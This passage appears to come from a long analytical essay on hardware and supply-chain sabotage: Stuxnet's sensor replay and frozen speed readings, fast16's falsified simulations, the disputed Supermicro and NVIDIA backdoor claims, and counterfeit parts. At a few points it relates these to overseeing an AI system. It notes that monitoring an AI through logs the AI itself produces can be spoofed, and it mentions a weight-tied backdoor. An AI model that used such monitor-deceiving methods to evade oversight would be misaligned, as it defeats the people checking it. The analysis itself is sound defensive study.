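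The first version of Stuxnet turned this protection system against the centrifuges. It closed the valves in the first two and last two stages of a cascade, so gas kept flowing in but couldn't leave. It also kept the release valves shut. Langner thinks it did so by recalibrating the pressure sensors so that any pressure counted as normal, though he isn't certain. The rising pressure put extra stress on the rotors.

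If the valve attack had continued, the gas would eventually have solidified and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Stuxnet monitored their condition and stopped before that point. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, because sudden mass failure would have led the engineers to the cause. Symantec's 2011 report had described this part of the code as unfinished because it was disabled in the later versions. McDonald and colleagues then found the 2007 version, which contained the valve attack.

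The later versions changed the rotors' speed through the frequency converters, devices that control how fast a motor turns. In these motors,

revolutions per minute = 60 × frequency in hertz.

After recording about 13 days of normal operation, Stuxnet raised the frequency from the normal 1,050 hertz (63,000 revolutions per minute) to 1,410 hertz (84,600 revolutions per minute) for 15 minutes. The stress that spinning causes in a rotor's wall grows with the square of the speed, so it would have risen by a factor of (1,410/1,050)², or about 1.8.

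About 27 days later, Stuxnet lowered the frequency to 2 hertz, almost a standstill, and then raised it back to 1,064 hertz, all within a 50-minute sequence. A rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds and may break each time it passes through one of them, whether slowing down or speeding up. After another 27 days, the cycle began again with the higher speed.

### What the operators saw

Langner points out that many accounts of Stuxnet mix up its two attacks when they say that it replayed normal readings while the centrifuges spun out of control.

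In the pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor data and replayed it in a loop to the controller's normal program. Symantec put the attack phase at about seven minutes, so the loop would have repeated about 20 times. The normal program kept running and sending commands, but they no longer reached the valves. Alarms that relied on the same data would not have gone off.

The speed attack used a cruder method. It suspended the controller's normal program, including the part that updated the stored speed of each rotor. Any monitor that read the speed from the controller would have kept showing the last normal value for up to 50 minutes. This was convincing enough because the speed normally stays constant, so a frozen reading would look normal.

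These descriptions are based on the code. No public record shows what appeared on the screens at Natanz, and Langner couldn't confirm that the plant used the Siemens monitoring software for rotor speeds. He thinks workers could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection. A speed sensor wired to its own display would also have revealed the attack, since Stuxnet could falsify only the data that passed through the infected controllers. Anyone who monitors an AI system through logs the system itself produces takes a similar risk.

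In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quotes Langner's estimate that more than half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant. Langner believes they must have tested the code on a working copy of a cascade, filled with real uranium gas. Even then, the pressure attack would have stopped working if Iran had changed the number of centrifuges or stages in a cascade, as it later did. The HAMLOCK backdoor has a similar weakness because it is tied to one model's weights.

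### How much damage Stuxnet did

International inspectors who visited Natanz in January 2010 noticed that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. According to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from a book by Kim Zetter, the technicians replacing them seemed as puzzled as the inspectors. In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The Institute considered Stuxnet a plausible cause.

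Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers were infected, and this type of centrifuge broke often anyway. Langner accepts that the failures could in theory have had a different cause, but he estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years. He argues that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed it for longer, since in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

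The two-year figure is one well-informed analyst's guess, and the true delay may have been shorter because Iran had spare centrifuges. The harm to the engineers' confidence is even harder to measure. Langner thinks the attackers also intended this harm, because engineers who can't explain a fault may blame themselves or their design.

### Press accounts of a Dutch recruit

Journalists have since reported that someone working for Dutch intelligence brought the first version into Natanz. In 2019, Zetter and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk wrote that the Dutch service had recruited an Iranian engineer, who gathered information about the plant and then helped install Stuxnet. In January 2024, Modderkolk's newspaper, *de Volkskrant*, instead identified the person as a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Zetter dates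 the installation to autumn 2007 and attributes it to "a Dutch mole".

These accounts rely on unnamed sources and disagree about who the man was. They could still be right in outline, since Langner concluded from the code alone that someone had to install the first version by hand or pass on an infected project file. They also don't conflict with the evidence about the five companies, because that evidence concerns the versions released from 2009 onwards. The forensic reports don't identify such a person, and their findings don't depend on there having been one.

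### Maroochy and Havex

A better-documented case of deliberate sabotage by a contractor's former employee took place in Australia in 2000. Vitek Boden had worked for the company that installed radio-controlled sewage pumps for Maroochy Shire Council in Queensland. After he left, the council turned him down for a job. Over about two months, he drove around the area with a laptop and a two-way radio, posed as a pumping station on the radio network, and sent false commands. He did this at least 46 times and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

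Boden did not try to show the operators normal readings. He disabled the alarms at four pumping stations, but the staff could still see that pumps had stopped and that stations had lost contact. They at first suspected faults in the new equipment. An engineer then recorded the radio traffic and concluded that a person was interfering with the system. Boden needed far less skill than Stuxnet's developers because he already knew how the pumps worked and still had the equipment to communicate with them after his employment ended.

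Havex is a spying program that security companies described in 2014. The attackers behind it broke into the websites of at least three European suppliers of industrial equipment and hid Havex in software that customers downloaded. Engineers who installed the software unknowingly installed Havex too, so the attackers didn't need anyone to visit the customers' sites. One supplier noticed quickly, but customers had already downloaded its altered software about 250 times.

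Havex searched the victim's network for industrial equipment and sent back details. The security companies didn't report that it had changed any industrial process, so it is evidence of a route, not of sabotage. The route is efficient because a single altered download can reach customers the attackers have never identified. In 2022, American prosecutors charged three Russian intelligence officers over the campaign.

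### fast16 and the falsified calculations

An older program falsified the results of calculations, rather than readings from machines as Stuxnet did. The report *fast16* (2026), by the American security company SentinelOne, describes this malware, whose main parts date from 2005. It altered certain engineering programs while the computer was reading them from the disk. Most of its 101 rules redirected the engineering program or located data within it, but the malware also inserted a block of arithmetic that changed numbers.

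Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that the targets were LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives. Two of its three methods began lowering values such as pressure when the simulated material's density passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it reaches 30 only under the compression of an implosion bomb.

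In one method, the reported pressure falls steadily from its true value at a density of 30 to 1% of that value at 60. If the decline is a straight line, the fraction reported at density ρ is

1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30)/30.

At a density of 31.5, the program would report about 95% of the true pressure, and at a density of 33, about 90%. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that engineers would probably not have found an error of 1% to 5% unusual.

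He and Zetter think the attackers wanted sound designs to look like failures, so that engineers would waste months fixing a problem that didn't exist. Symantec is less sure what the engineers would have concluded, because changing one output without changing the others could have produced inconsistencies that an expert would notice. The malware supported up to ten versions of the two programs, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had gone back to the older version to escape the strange results, and the attackers had found out and targeted that version too.

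The malware also copied itself to other computers on the same local network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine could have got the same wrong answer. SentinelOne notes that a separate system would have exposed the error.

Of the sabotage described so far, fast16 comes closest to changing the results a computer calculates, but it affected only a few known formulas in two commercial programs. The attack needed no change to the processor, which carried out the altered instructions correctly.

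Neither company explains how fast16 first entered its target, so it can't be counted as a contractor case. No victim has come forward. Albright is confident that the target was Iran, though he doesn't rule out North Korea or Syria. In a leaked file, the US National Security Agency told its hackers to ignore fast16 if they came across it, which suggests that the United States or an ally wrote it. SentinelOne says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years. Zetter disputes this, and McDonald and colleagues date Stuxnet's development to as early as November 2005, which supports her.

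## The Supermicro reports and other disputed claims

Security companies could work out what Stuxnet and fast16 did because they had copies of the code. Several well-known accusations of hardware tampering lack such evidence, and the most famous are in Bloomberg's reports about the American server maker Supermicro. Readers judging such a claim can ask separately whether the tampering is technically possible, whether investigators pursued a suspicion, and whether anyone has produced an altered device for independent examination. People on both sides of these disputes often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled.

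### Bloomberg's report of chips on server boards

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had got factories to hide tiny chips on the motherboards, or main circuit boards, of Supermicro servers. Supermicro assembled products in California, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but contractors in China made nearly all its motherboards, according to the security journalist Krebs (2018).

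According to the security company Duo's summary of the allegations, agents from a Chinese army unit that specialised in hardware attacks approached the contractors. Middlemen who claimed to represent Supermicro, or hinted at government connections, allegedly asked plant managers to change the boards' design and at first offered bribes. The implant was supposedly not much bigger than a grain of rice. CyberScoop's *NSA official* reports that it allegedly exposed about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

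Bloomberg reported that Amazon found the chips first, while examining Elemental Technologies, a video-compression company that it bought in 2015. According to SiliconANGLE's (2018) summary of the report, an outside firm that Amazon hired noticed a chip that wasn't in the boards' original design. Bloomberg also reported that Apple had found malicious chips in 2015 and told the FBI.

Cult of Mac counts 17 sources for Bloomberg's story, including six current and former national security officials and three Apple insiders, but they did not all vouch for the same facts. One official and two people at AWS supplied much of the detail about Amazon and Elemental. SecurityWeek reported that Apple told Congress some of the allegations rested on a single anonymous source. One of the few people Bloomberg named later disavowed the story.

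Five days after its first report, Bloomberg published another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro*, security expert Yossi Appleboum had given Bloomberg documents and other evidence of a tampered Supermicro server. Bloomberg named its main source this time, but outsiders still had no altered board to examine.

### The denials

These denials left the companies very little room to admit part of the story later. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted weaknesses in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was under no gag order. It also disputed details that outsiders could in principle check. For example, it said that about 2,000 Supermicro servers held data from Topsy, a company it owned, not 7,000 as Bloomberg had reported. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple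 found an infected driver (a small program that controls a device) on one Supermicro server in a laboratory.

AWS's security chief, Steve Schmidt, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, and that this report had found no altered hardware. He also rejected Bloomberg's claim that Amazon had found malicious chips in a Beijing data centre. Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found such chips and that no customer had told it of any. According to Fortune (2018), Supermicro also said that no government agency had ever contacted it about the matter.

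Government agencies mostly supported the companies. Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms’ China hack denials* (2018) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security, like Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it had no reason to doubt their statements. This was weaker than saying the attack had not happened. A few days later the department's head, Kirstjen Nielsen, told senators that it had no evidence to support the story.

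Rob Joyce of the NSA told a business audience that he had "pretty great access" and still couldn't find a lead to follow. Companies had searched for the chips and found nothing, and he asked anyone who knew of tampering to come forward. His statement carries some weight because an official protecting a secret would have had little reason to invite more evidence.

The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and said his words should not imply that one existed. FBI policy would have required him to avoid implying that whether or not agents were investigating, so his answer does not support 9to5Mac's (2018) reading of it as a hint that there was no investigation. He did warn senators to be careful what they read, which sounds sceptical, though it is hard to know how much he meant by it.

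### The audit and Bloomberg's response

Supermicro hired an outside firm to look for the implants. In December 2018, the company told customers that the firm had tested a "representative sample" of its motherboards, including the type shown in Bloomberg's story, boards the named companies had bought, and more recent boards. The firm found no malicious hardware. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, cited a person familiar with the work who identified the firm as the investigations company Nardello & Co.

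The audit was a reasonable test of the claim that implants were widespread, but it is much less informative about a few boards meant for particular customers. If, for example, the firm had tested 100 boards and one in 1,000 had an implant, the chance of testing at least one altered board would have been 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, by the sampling formula used earlier for chips. *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (Fleishman, 2018) also noted that Supermicro paid for the audit and did not publish the report. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how many boards the firm had tested or how closely it had looked at each one.

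Apple and Supermicro demanded that Bloomberg retract its story. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, pointed out that Bloomberg had not produced an affected motherboard (MacRumors, *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain*, 2018). Bloomberg replied in October that it stood by its story and was confident in its reporting and sources. When Fleishman asked about the audit, Bloomberg declined to comment.

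### The 2021 follow-up

Bloomberg made a broader claim on 12 February 2021. It reported that China had exploited products from Supermicro, Lenovo and other companies since at least 2008, and that the American government had known for most of that time and tried to keep it secret. Bloomberg cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. It also described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012, in which agents obtained warrants to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro employees.

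The follow-up persuaded some people who had doubted the first report. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) thought the attack was plausible but probably not real, because someone would have published a photograph of the chip and spies had easier ways to compromise systems. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, Schneier (2021) described the new claims as a major story and repeated them without that scepticism.

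Others were unconvinced by Bloomberg's new story. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, observed that Bloomberg had not tried to strengthen its claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned the companies only because they had asked for retractions. He quoted Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas, who objected to relying on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" for such a serious claim when so many officials had rejected it. Supermicro (2021) called the story a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and quoted the NSA, which stood by its 2018 comments and said it could not confirm the new claims. Bloomberg has never retracted the first report.

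### How the Supermicro claims stand

Trammell Hudson showed with a prototype on a Supermicro board that a board implant of this general kind is possible. The NSA's catalogue also listed hardware that technicians added to other companies' servers, so intelligence agencies do use such methods. But the attack Bloomberg described would have been harder than having a technician alter one server, because the attackers would have had to change boards during manufacture, produce suitable chips and get them past Supermicro's and its customers' checks. The Supermicro firmware flaws that Binarly found in 2025 support Schneier's point that there are easier ways to get in.

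Investigators probably had concerns about Supermicro. The FBI investigation is the most credible part of Bloomberg's reporting, because several former officials described it and it is compatible with many of the denials. Supermicro could honestly say that no agency had contacted it if agents were secretly watching its employees. But the FBI has not publicly confirmed the investigation, and Hackett notes that its outcome is unknown. An investigation of employees also isn't evidence that anyone altered a board.

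Nobody has produced a tampered board for independent examination. This is the strongest reason to doubt the 2018 report in particular, because Bloomberg alleged that so many companies had received such boards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 30 companies independently had a 10% chance of letting a tampered board reach an outside examiner in the following eight years. The chance that none would do so is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the report were false, no board would appear, so the lack of one would reduce the odds that the report was true by a factor of about 24. A secrecy order could have silenced all the companies, so they may not have acted independently. But Apple said it was under no such order, and a board could have reached the public through a resale or a careless employee.

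The original claim about Apple and Amazon is therefore probably wrong, at least as Bloomberg described it. A smaller incident involving Supermicro equipment is still possible, and accounts of a real investigation could have become exaggerated as former officials repeated what they had heard.

In 2026, American prosecutors charged two Supermicro employees and a contractor with conspiring to send AI servers to China in breach of export controls. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* stresses that the company is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that the accused set out thousands of non-working replica servers for government inspectors, according to PC Gamer's *Supermicro 'committed to protecting America’s advanced technologies and intellectual property'*. The case has no bearing on Bloomberg's story about implants, but if the allegation is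 true, it shows that inspectors learn little by counting servers without switching them on.

### China's accusation against NVIDIA's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator gave two main grounds: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

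The first ground refers to real proposals. In May, Senator Tom Cotton and colleagues from both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Its supporters wanted to stop smugglers from taking the chips to countries where the United States bans their sale. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, an article on a Vietnamese trade site, reports that Representative Bill Foster said many existing chips, including NVIDIA's, already contained the necessary technology.

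This may be where much of the suspicion came from, but "the necessary technology" need not mean a hidden tracker. A location check needs a chip that can prove its identity, which NVIDIA's newer accelerators already do for attestation, and a server that can time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after time t can be no farther away than

d = c × t/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true limit is usually nearer 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can also delay it.

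NVIDIA later developed such a check. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that customers would install. It would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. The regulator questioned whether such features could give Americans access to secure systems, and NVIDIA firmly denied that they could. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that NVIDIA had still not released the tool.

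A remote shutdown function is technically possible, and NVIDIA's signed, closed firmware would be a convenient place to hide one. An official body also pursued the concern openly, which is not certain in the Supermicro case. But in its statement the regulator asked NVIDIA for documents and presented no altered chip, test result or suspicious code. A proposal to put tracking into future chips is not evidence that earlier ones contain it. The accusation against the H20 is therefore weaker than the controversy might suggest, although Chinese customers have good reason to worry about what American law may require of later chips.

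They could also worry about tampering during delivery. In December 2025, President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell another accelerator, the H200, to China on condition that the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that sales have been small and that Beijing has been slow to approve buyers. The route puts the chips within easy reach of the US government, whose NSA has intercepted and altered other equipment in transit. Nobody has publicly shown that this has happened to an H200, but the route is a more concrete reason for concern than anything in the regulator's statement about the H20.

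### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the form the electricity grid uses. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a radio could let someone reach the equipment by bypassing a utility's firewall. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of the concept of national security.

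Adding a radio is easy because manufacturers can buy one ready-made, and inspectors can find it by opening the device, without an electron microscope. In August 2025, the U.S. Federal Highway Administration advised operators of solar-powered roadside equipment to check for hidden radios. Yet Reuters' sources did not name a manufacturer or say how many devices were affected, and no independent laboratory has published an examination of one.

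Even if a radio were confirmed, its purpose would still be uncertain. A manufacturer might fit the same board to several models and forget to list a part that only some of them use. The US Department of Energy acknowledged that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but argued that buyers still needed to know about them. Reuters also reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. A supplier with ordinary remote maintenance access may be able to shut equipment down without a hidden radio.

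### The Syrian radar

The oldest of these claims has the least evidence. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian radar failed to give warning. Bloggers speculated that the radar's commercial processors contained a kill switch. Adee (2008) recounted the speculation in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and many later writers have cited the story as an example of a hardware trojan.

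In the same article, an anonymous American defence contractor said that a European chipmaker had built a remote kill switch into its processors. He did not connect those chips to the Syrian radar, but the two stories are easy to confuse. Such a kill switch is possible, but no known investigation concluded that one was present, and nobody has presented a chip from the radar. *Aviation Week* reported in 2007 that Israel had attacked the air defences electronically from outside, which would explain the failure without any tampering. The story shows what someone might attempt, but it shouldn't count as a known case of tampering.

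### Why accusation and denial are both cheap

An anonymous source who makes a false accusation seldom faces consequences, because disproving it takes so much work. Someone has to find the right boards and compare them with clean ones, or, if the claim is about a chip, may need years of microscope time. The accused company suffers financially whether or not the claim is disproved. Supermicro's shares fell by more than 40% after the 2018 report, according to Fleishman, and were still 20% below their September peak that December.

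A company that knows nobody can easily inspect its products can deny tampering with little risk, whether or not it has looked. Even a sincere denial may be wrong, because successful tampering would deceive the manufacturer too. A false denial is riskier when it is detailed. Apple's statements to Congress could have brought legal trouble and embarrassed its executives if an employee had produced records contradicting them, so they deserve more weight than a general assurance of quality.

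Secrecy makes both sides' claims harder to test. Former officials may know about a real investigation but be unable to show the file, and a reporter can't easily tell whether they saw the evidence or only heard about it. CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’* describes Senator Ron Johnson asking why he had learned of the alleged attack from Bloomberg, and blaming overclassification. An official who must always refuse to confirm or deny an investigation gives the same answer whether or not one exists, so the refusal isn't evidence either way. The ratio in the odds formula used earlier for hidden functions is then exactly 1.

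A claim is harder to invent when it includes something others can check, such as a model number, an X-ray or the device itself. Buyers of tampered Ledger wallets published photographs within days, and the company then examined affected devices. No one has produced comparable evidence for the accusations against Supermicro and NVIDIA.

The overseers of an AI enforcer would probably face accusations like these many times over several decades. Ignoring them all would be dangerous, but so would replacing equipment every time. An attacker could spread a false story about a trustworthy supplier to get the overseers to discard good servers and buy replacements from a company the attacker controlled. Reference X-rays like those in the GUNMAN search would make the overseers harder to manipulate by letting them check suspect boards before deciding whether to remove any.

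## What investigations of counterfeit parts have found

A counterfeit part is a component sold as something it is not. American investigators have found large numbers of suspected counterfeits, some of them in missile computers and military aircraft, whereas nobody has let outsiders examine one of the altered Supermicro boards that Bloomberg described. Counterfeiters usually want money rather than secrets, but a saboteur could use the same routes to get parts into important equipment.

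### Four kinds of counterfeit

Recycled parts are used chips that someone removes from discarded circuit boards and sells as new. Relabelled parts carry false markings, such as a date later than the real one or a speed higher than the chip can handle. Many counterfeits are both recycled and relabelled. Overproduced parts come from a factory that makes more chips than its customer ordered and sells the surplus without permission. Cloned parts are copies that another manufacturer makes without authorisation.

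Some kinds of counterfeit chip could carry a hardware trojan much more easily than others. A recycled or relabelled chip still contains the circuit its original manufacturer made, often many years earlier, so changing the label gives no opportunity to add a trojan. An overproduced chip normally comes from the same masks as the genuine ones and would share any trojan they had. But a cloner has to make new silicon and could add a trojan to it.

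*The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a US Senate hearing in November 2011, describes how workers in the Chinese city of Shantou recycled chips. They took the chips off scrap boards, washed them in a river and dried them on the pavement. They sanded off the old markings, recoated the surface to hide the scratches, and printed new markings. Thomas Sharpe, an American parts distributor, had visited Shantou and the markets of nearby Shenzhen in 2008. His interpreter told him that local manufacturers knowingly bought counterfeits at 70% below the normal price, although up to 15% might not work. If 15% failed, each working chip cost about 35% of the normal price (0.30/0.85).

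Buyers who want reliable parts may end up in the same market when the original manufacturer stops production, because the only sellers left may be independent distributors and brokers, who often can't show where a part came from. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, said that a manufacturer might make a chip for 18 months, while the military system that uses it stays in service for 18 years or longer.

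Overproduced and cloned parts can enter supply through the same sellers, even while the genuine part is still in production. Akhoundov describes a case that could involve either kind in the *2025 Annual Report* of ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts. The connector maker Omnetics learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had made.

An AI enforcer's operators would face the same shortage if they tried to keep one generation of servers running for decades. They could regularly move to newer models, or they could buy a large stock of spares before production ended and guard it.

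### The Senate inquiry

The hearing was part of an inquiry by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012), which published its report the following May. Committee staff asked large defence contractors and some of their testing companies which suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases, involving more than a million parts from over 650 suppliers. Staff then traced more than 100 cases back through the supply chain. Over 70% of the parts in these cases came from China, and most of the others from known resale points in Britain and Canada.

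A company in Shenzhen sold one batch of transistors to a British distributor, which sold them to a company in California, which sold them to a broadcasting company in Massachusetts. The broadcasting company sent them to a recycler in 72 pounds of surplus parts to be scrapped. The recycler, which also traded in components, sold the transistors as new because they seemed to be in their original packaging. A Texas firm built them into filters for Raytheon, which used the filters in night-vision equipment for Navy helicopters. Raytheon learned of the problem only from the committee's investigation.

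Tests often missed counterfeits because sellers knew how buyers tested. In one case, a Chinese supplier chose 18 memory chips for a distributor to test. After they passed, the supplier sold more than 10,000 for use in aircraft displays made by L-3 Communications. If 20% of a batch is counterfeit, 18 chips picked at random have about a 98% chance of including at least one counterfeit (1 − 0.8^18 ≈ 0.98), but this calculation doesn't apply when the seller picks the chips. L-3 discovered the problem after the chip's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 27%.

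Contractors and manufacturers disagreed about how much a counterfeit matters once it has passed every test. A Boeing engineer told the committee that many used parts are about as reliable as new ones. Xilinx, whose chips counterfeiters had recycled, replied that the heat used to remove a chip can cause hidden damage and that nobody could predict how long such a chip would last. Xilinx had a commercial interest in discouraging the use of recycled chips, but the director of the US Missile Defense Agency gave a similar warning.

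The committee's conclusions are about unreliable parts, fraud and poor reporting, and don't describe any chip with malicious circuitry. They also don't include a rate of counterfeiting, because calculating one would require the total number of parts the companies had bought or inspected.

### Undercover purchases by the GAO

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to try buying military-grade parts online. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators invented a company, with employees and a website, and applied to join three trading platforms. Two accepted it, and none of the three contacted its references.

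GAO investigators bought 16 parts. Seven had real part numbers but were obsolete or rare. Five had real part numbers but dates later than the last production run. The other four had part numbers that matched no real product. Vendors usually replied within a day, and 334 of the 396 vendors that responded were in China. Among the vendors with the lowest prices, GAO bought from the first to provide enough information for a purchase. All 16 parts came from China, and none was legitimate.

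Sharpe's company, SMT Corporation, tested the 12 parts with real part numbers. A solvent applied to one part revealed traces of another manufacturer's name and part number. X-ray tests showed that the metal legs of several parts lacked the 3% lead that military standards require. SMT sells parts and testing services, so it could benefit if buyers thought counterfeits were common. But the original manufacturer confirmed that the dates on some parts were impossible.

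GAO warned that its sample can't show how common counterfeits are. It had asked for parts that were scarce or did not exist and had bought from the cheapest sellers, so it was unlikely to find an honest seller.

The tests were meant to expose false labels, not hidden functions. SMT opened the packages and examined the silicon under a microscope, but the published results mainly concern markings and differences within a batch. A well-made clone with correct markings and a hidden trojan might have passed.

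### What the annual counts measure

Suppose buyers purchase N parts, a fraction p of the parts are counterfeit, and buyers notice a fraction d of the counterfeits and report a fraction r of those they notice. The number of reported parts is then

R = N × p × d × r.

For example, with invented numbers, if buyers purchase a million parts and 1% are counterfeit, there are 10,000 counterfeits. If buyers notice 10% of these and report 15% of the ones they notice, there will be 150 reports. A rule that doubled the reporting rate would raise this to 300, even if the number of counterfeits stayed the same.

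Official counts have differed widely for reasons like this. The Senate hearing record cites a US Commerce Department survey of 387 companies and organisations. Defence agencies and contractors also report suspected counterfeits to the GIDEP database.

| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department survey | 2008 | 9,356 incidents |
| Senate Armed Services Committee | Two years, 2009–2010 | About 1,800 cases |
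| GIDEP | Two years, 2009–2010 | 271 reports |
| GIDEP | Five fiscal years, 2011–2015 | 526 reports |
| ERAI | 2025 | 748 parts |

The GIDEP reports from 2009 and 2010 covered at most about 15% of the Senate's cases. Reporting later became compulsory, but GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) found that nobody was checking whether defence agencies complied. The agencies also disagreed about how much evidence a report needed. Officials attributed the fall in reports after 2012 partly to better purchasing, which may be true, but also said that congressional attention had raised the earlier numbers.

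ERAI's latest count has similar problems. The 748 parts reported in 2025 were 29.1% fewer than the 1,055 in Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*. But 248 of the 2024 parts came from one batch of fan assemblies that the US government reported, and without them the fall was about 7%. The 2025 total also includes parts that merely failed to meet their specification, and about 69% of it, or roughly 515 parts, were suspected counterfeits. The Department of Energy (2025) excluded merely defective items when it reviewed its own reports, so its figures aren't directly comparable with ERAI's.

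Independent distributors and testing laboratories supplied about 80% of ERAI's reports in 2025, while component manufacturers supplied 4%. ERAI's data therefore reflect what distributors and laboratories look for more than what is inside machines in use.

Many suspected counterfeits work well enough to pass an electrical test. Of those reported in 2025, 24% had passed one and 12% had failed. The rest apparently had no electrical result on record, so about two-thirds of those with a result had passed. This isn't a reliable pass rate, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports, and ERAI doesn't count a part as a suspected counterfeit if an electrical failure is the only evidence.

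About 60% of the parts were obsolete, but 36% were still in production, so buying only current models doesn't remove the risk. Akhoundov suggests that advanced AI components are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and subject to regulatory controls. But an AI server also contains many simpler parts, such as memory chips and voltage regulators, which are easier targets.

### Fake Cisco equipment in military systems

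Onur Aksoy of Miami sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment through at least 19 companies and about 25 shops on Amazon and eBay. A federal judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison on 1 May 2024. He imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). Most were older Cisco models, some discarded, that counterfeiters had altered to look like newer and more expensive ones. The counterfeiters often added pirated software and components that bypassed Cisco's checks on licences and authenticity.

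Investigators found the counterfeit devices in hospitals, schools and classified government systems, and in systems that support fighter jets and other military aircraft. One official mentioned flight simulators for the F-15 and P-8, where a fake switch is less alarming than it would be in an aircraft's own controls.

American customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, but Aksoy often reordered from the same suppliers after a seizure. Cisco also sent him seven letters telling him to stop. His companies took in more than $100 million. The Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies and Entities Charged in Scheme to Traffic* (2022) put the equipment's retail value at over $1 billion, but the 2024 announcement put it at hundreds of millions.

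Aksoy pleaded guilty to conspiracy and mail fraud. Prosecutors said the equipment often broke down, but did not claim that it spied on anyone. A spy would have had good reason to make it more reliable, since people examining a broken switch might discover the tampering.

### What F-Secure found inside two fake switches

In autumn 2019, some of an IT company's Cisco switches stopped working after a software upgrade. The company later learned that they were probably counterfeit. F-Secure, a security company, compared two of them with a genuine switch. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how the counterfeiters defeated Cisco's protections.

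The switch is supposed to run only startup software that carries a valid signature. In the first counterfeit, someone had soldered a small extra circuit to the wires of a memory chip. The switch's security processor read one file from that chip twice, first to check its signature and then to run it. The extra circuit changed part of the file only on the second read. The altered file made the processor compare only two bytes when it checked certain other signatures. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so a forger could find a match by trial and error.

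The altered startup software then changed Cisco's main program in memory, after the program had passed its own check. The stored copy still matched Cisco's original, so an administrator who compared the two would have found no difference. Trammell Hudson demonstrated a similar method with a prototype implant on a Supermicro board, but the implant described here was in equipment that a company had bought and used.

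The makers of the second counterfeit had gone further, redesigning the circuit board and replacing the memory chip with an unknown chip whose markings had been removed with a laser. Janushkevich thought they must have had Cisco's design files or spent a lot of money reproducing the board.

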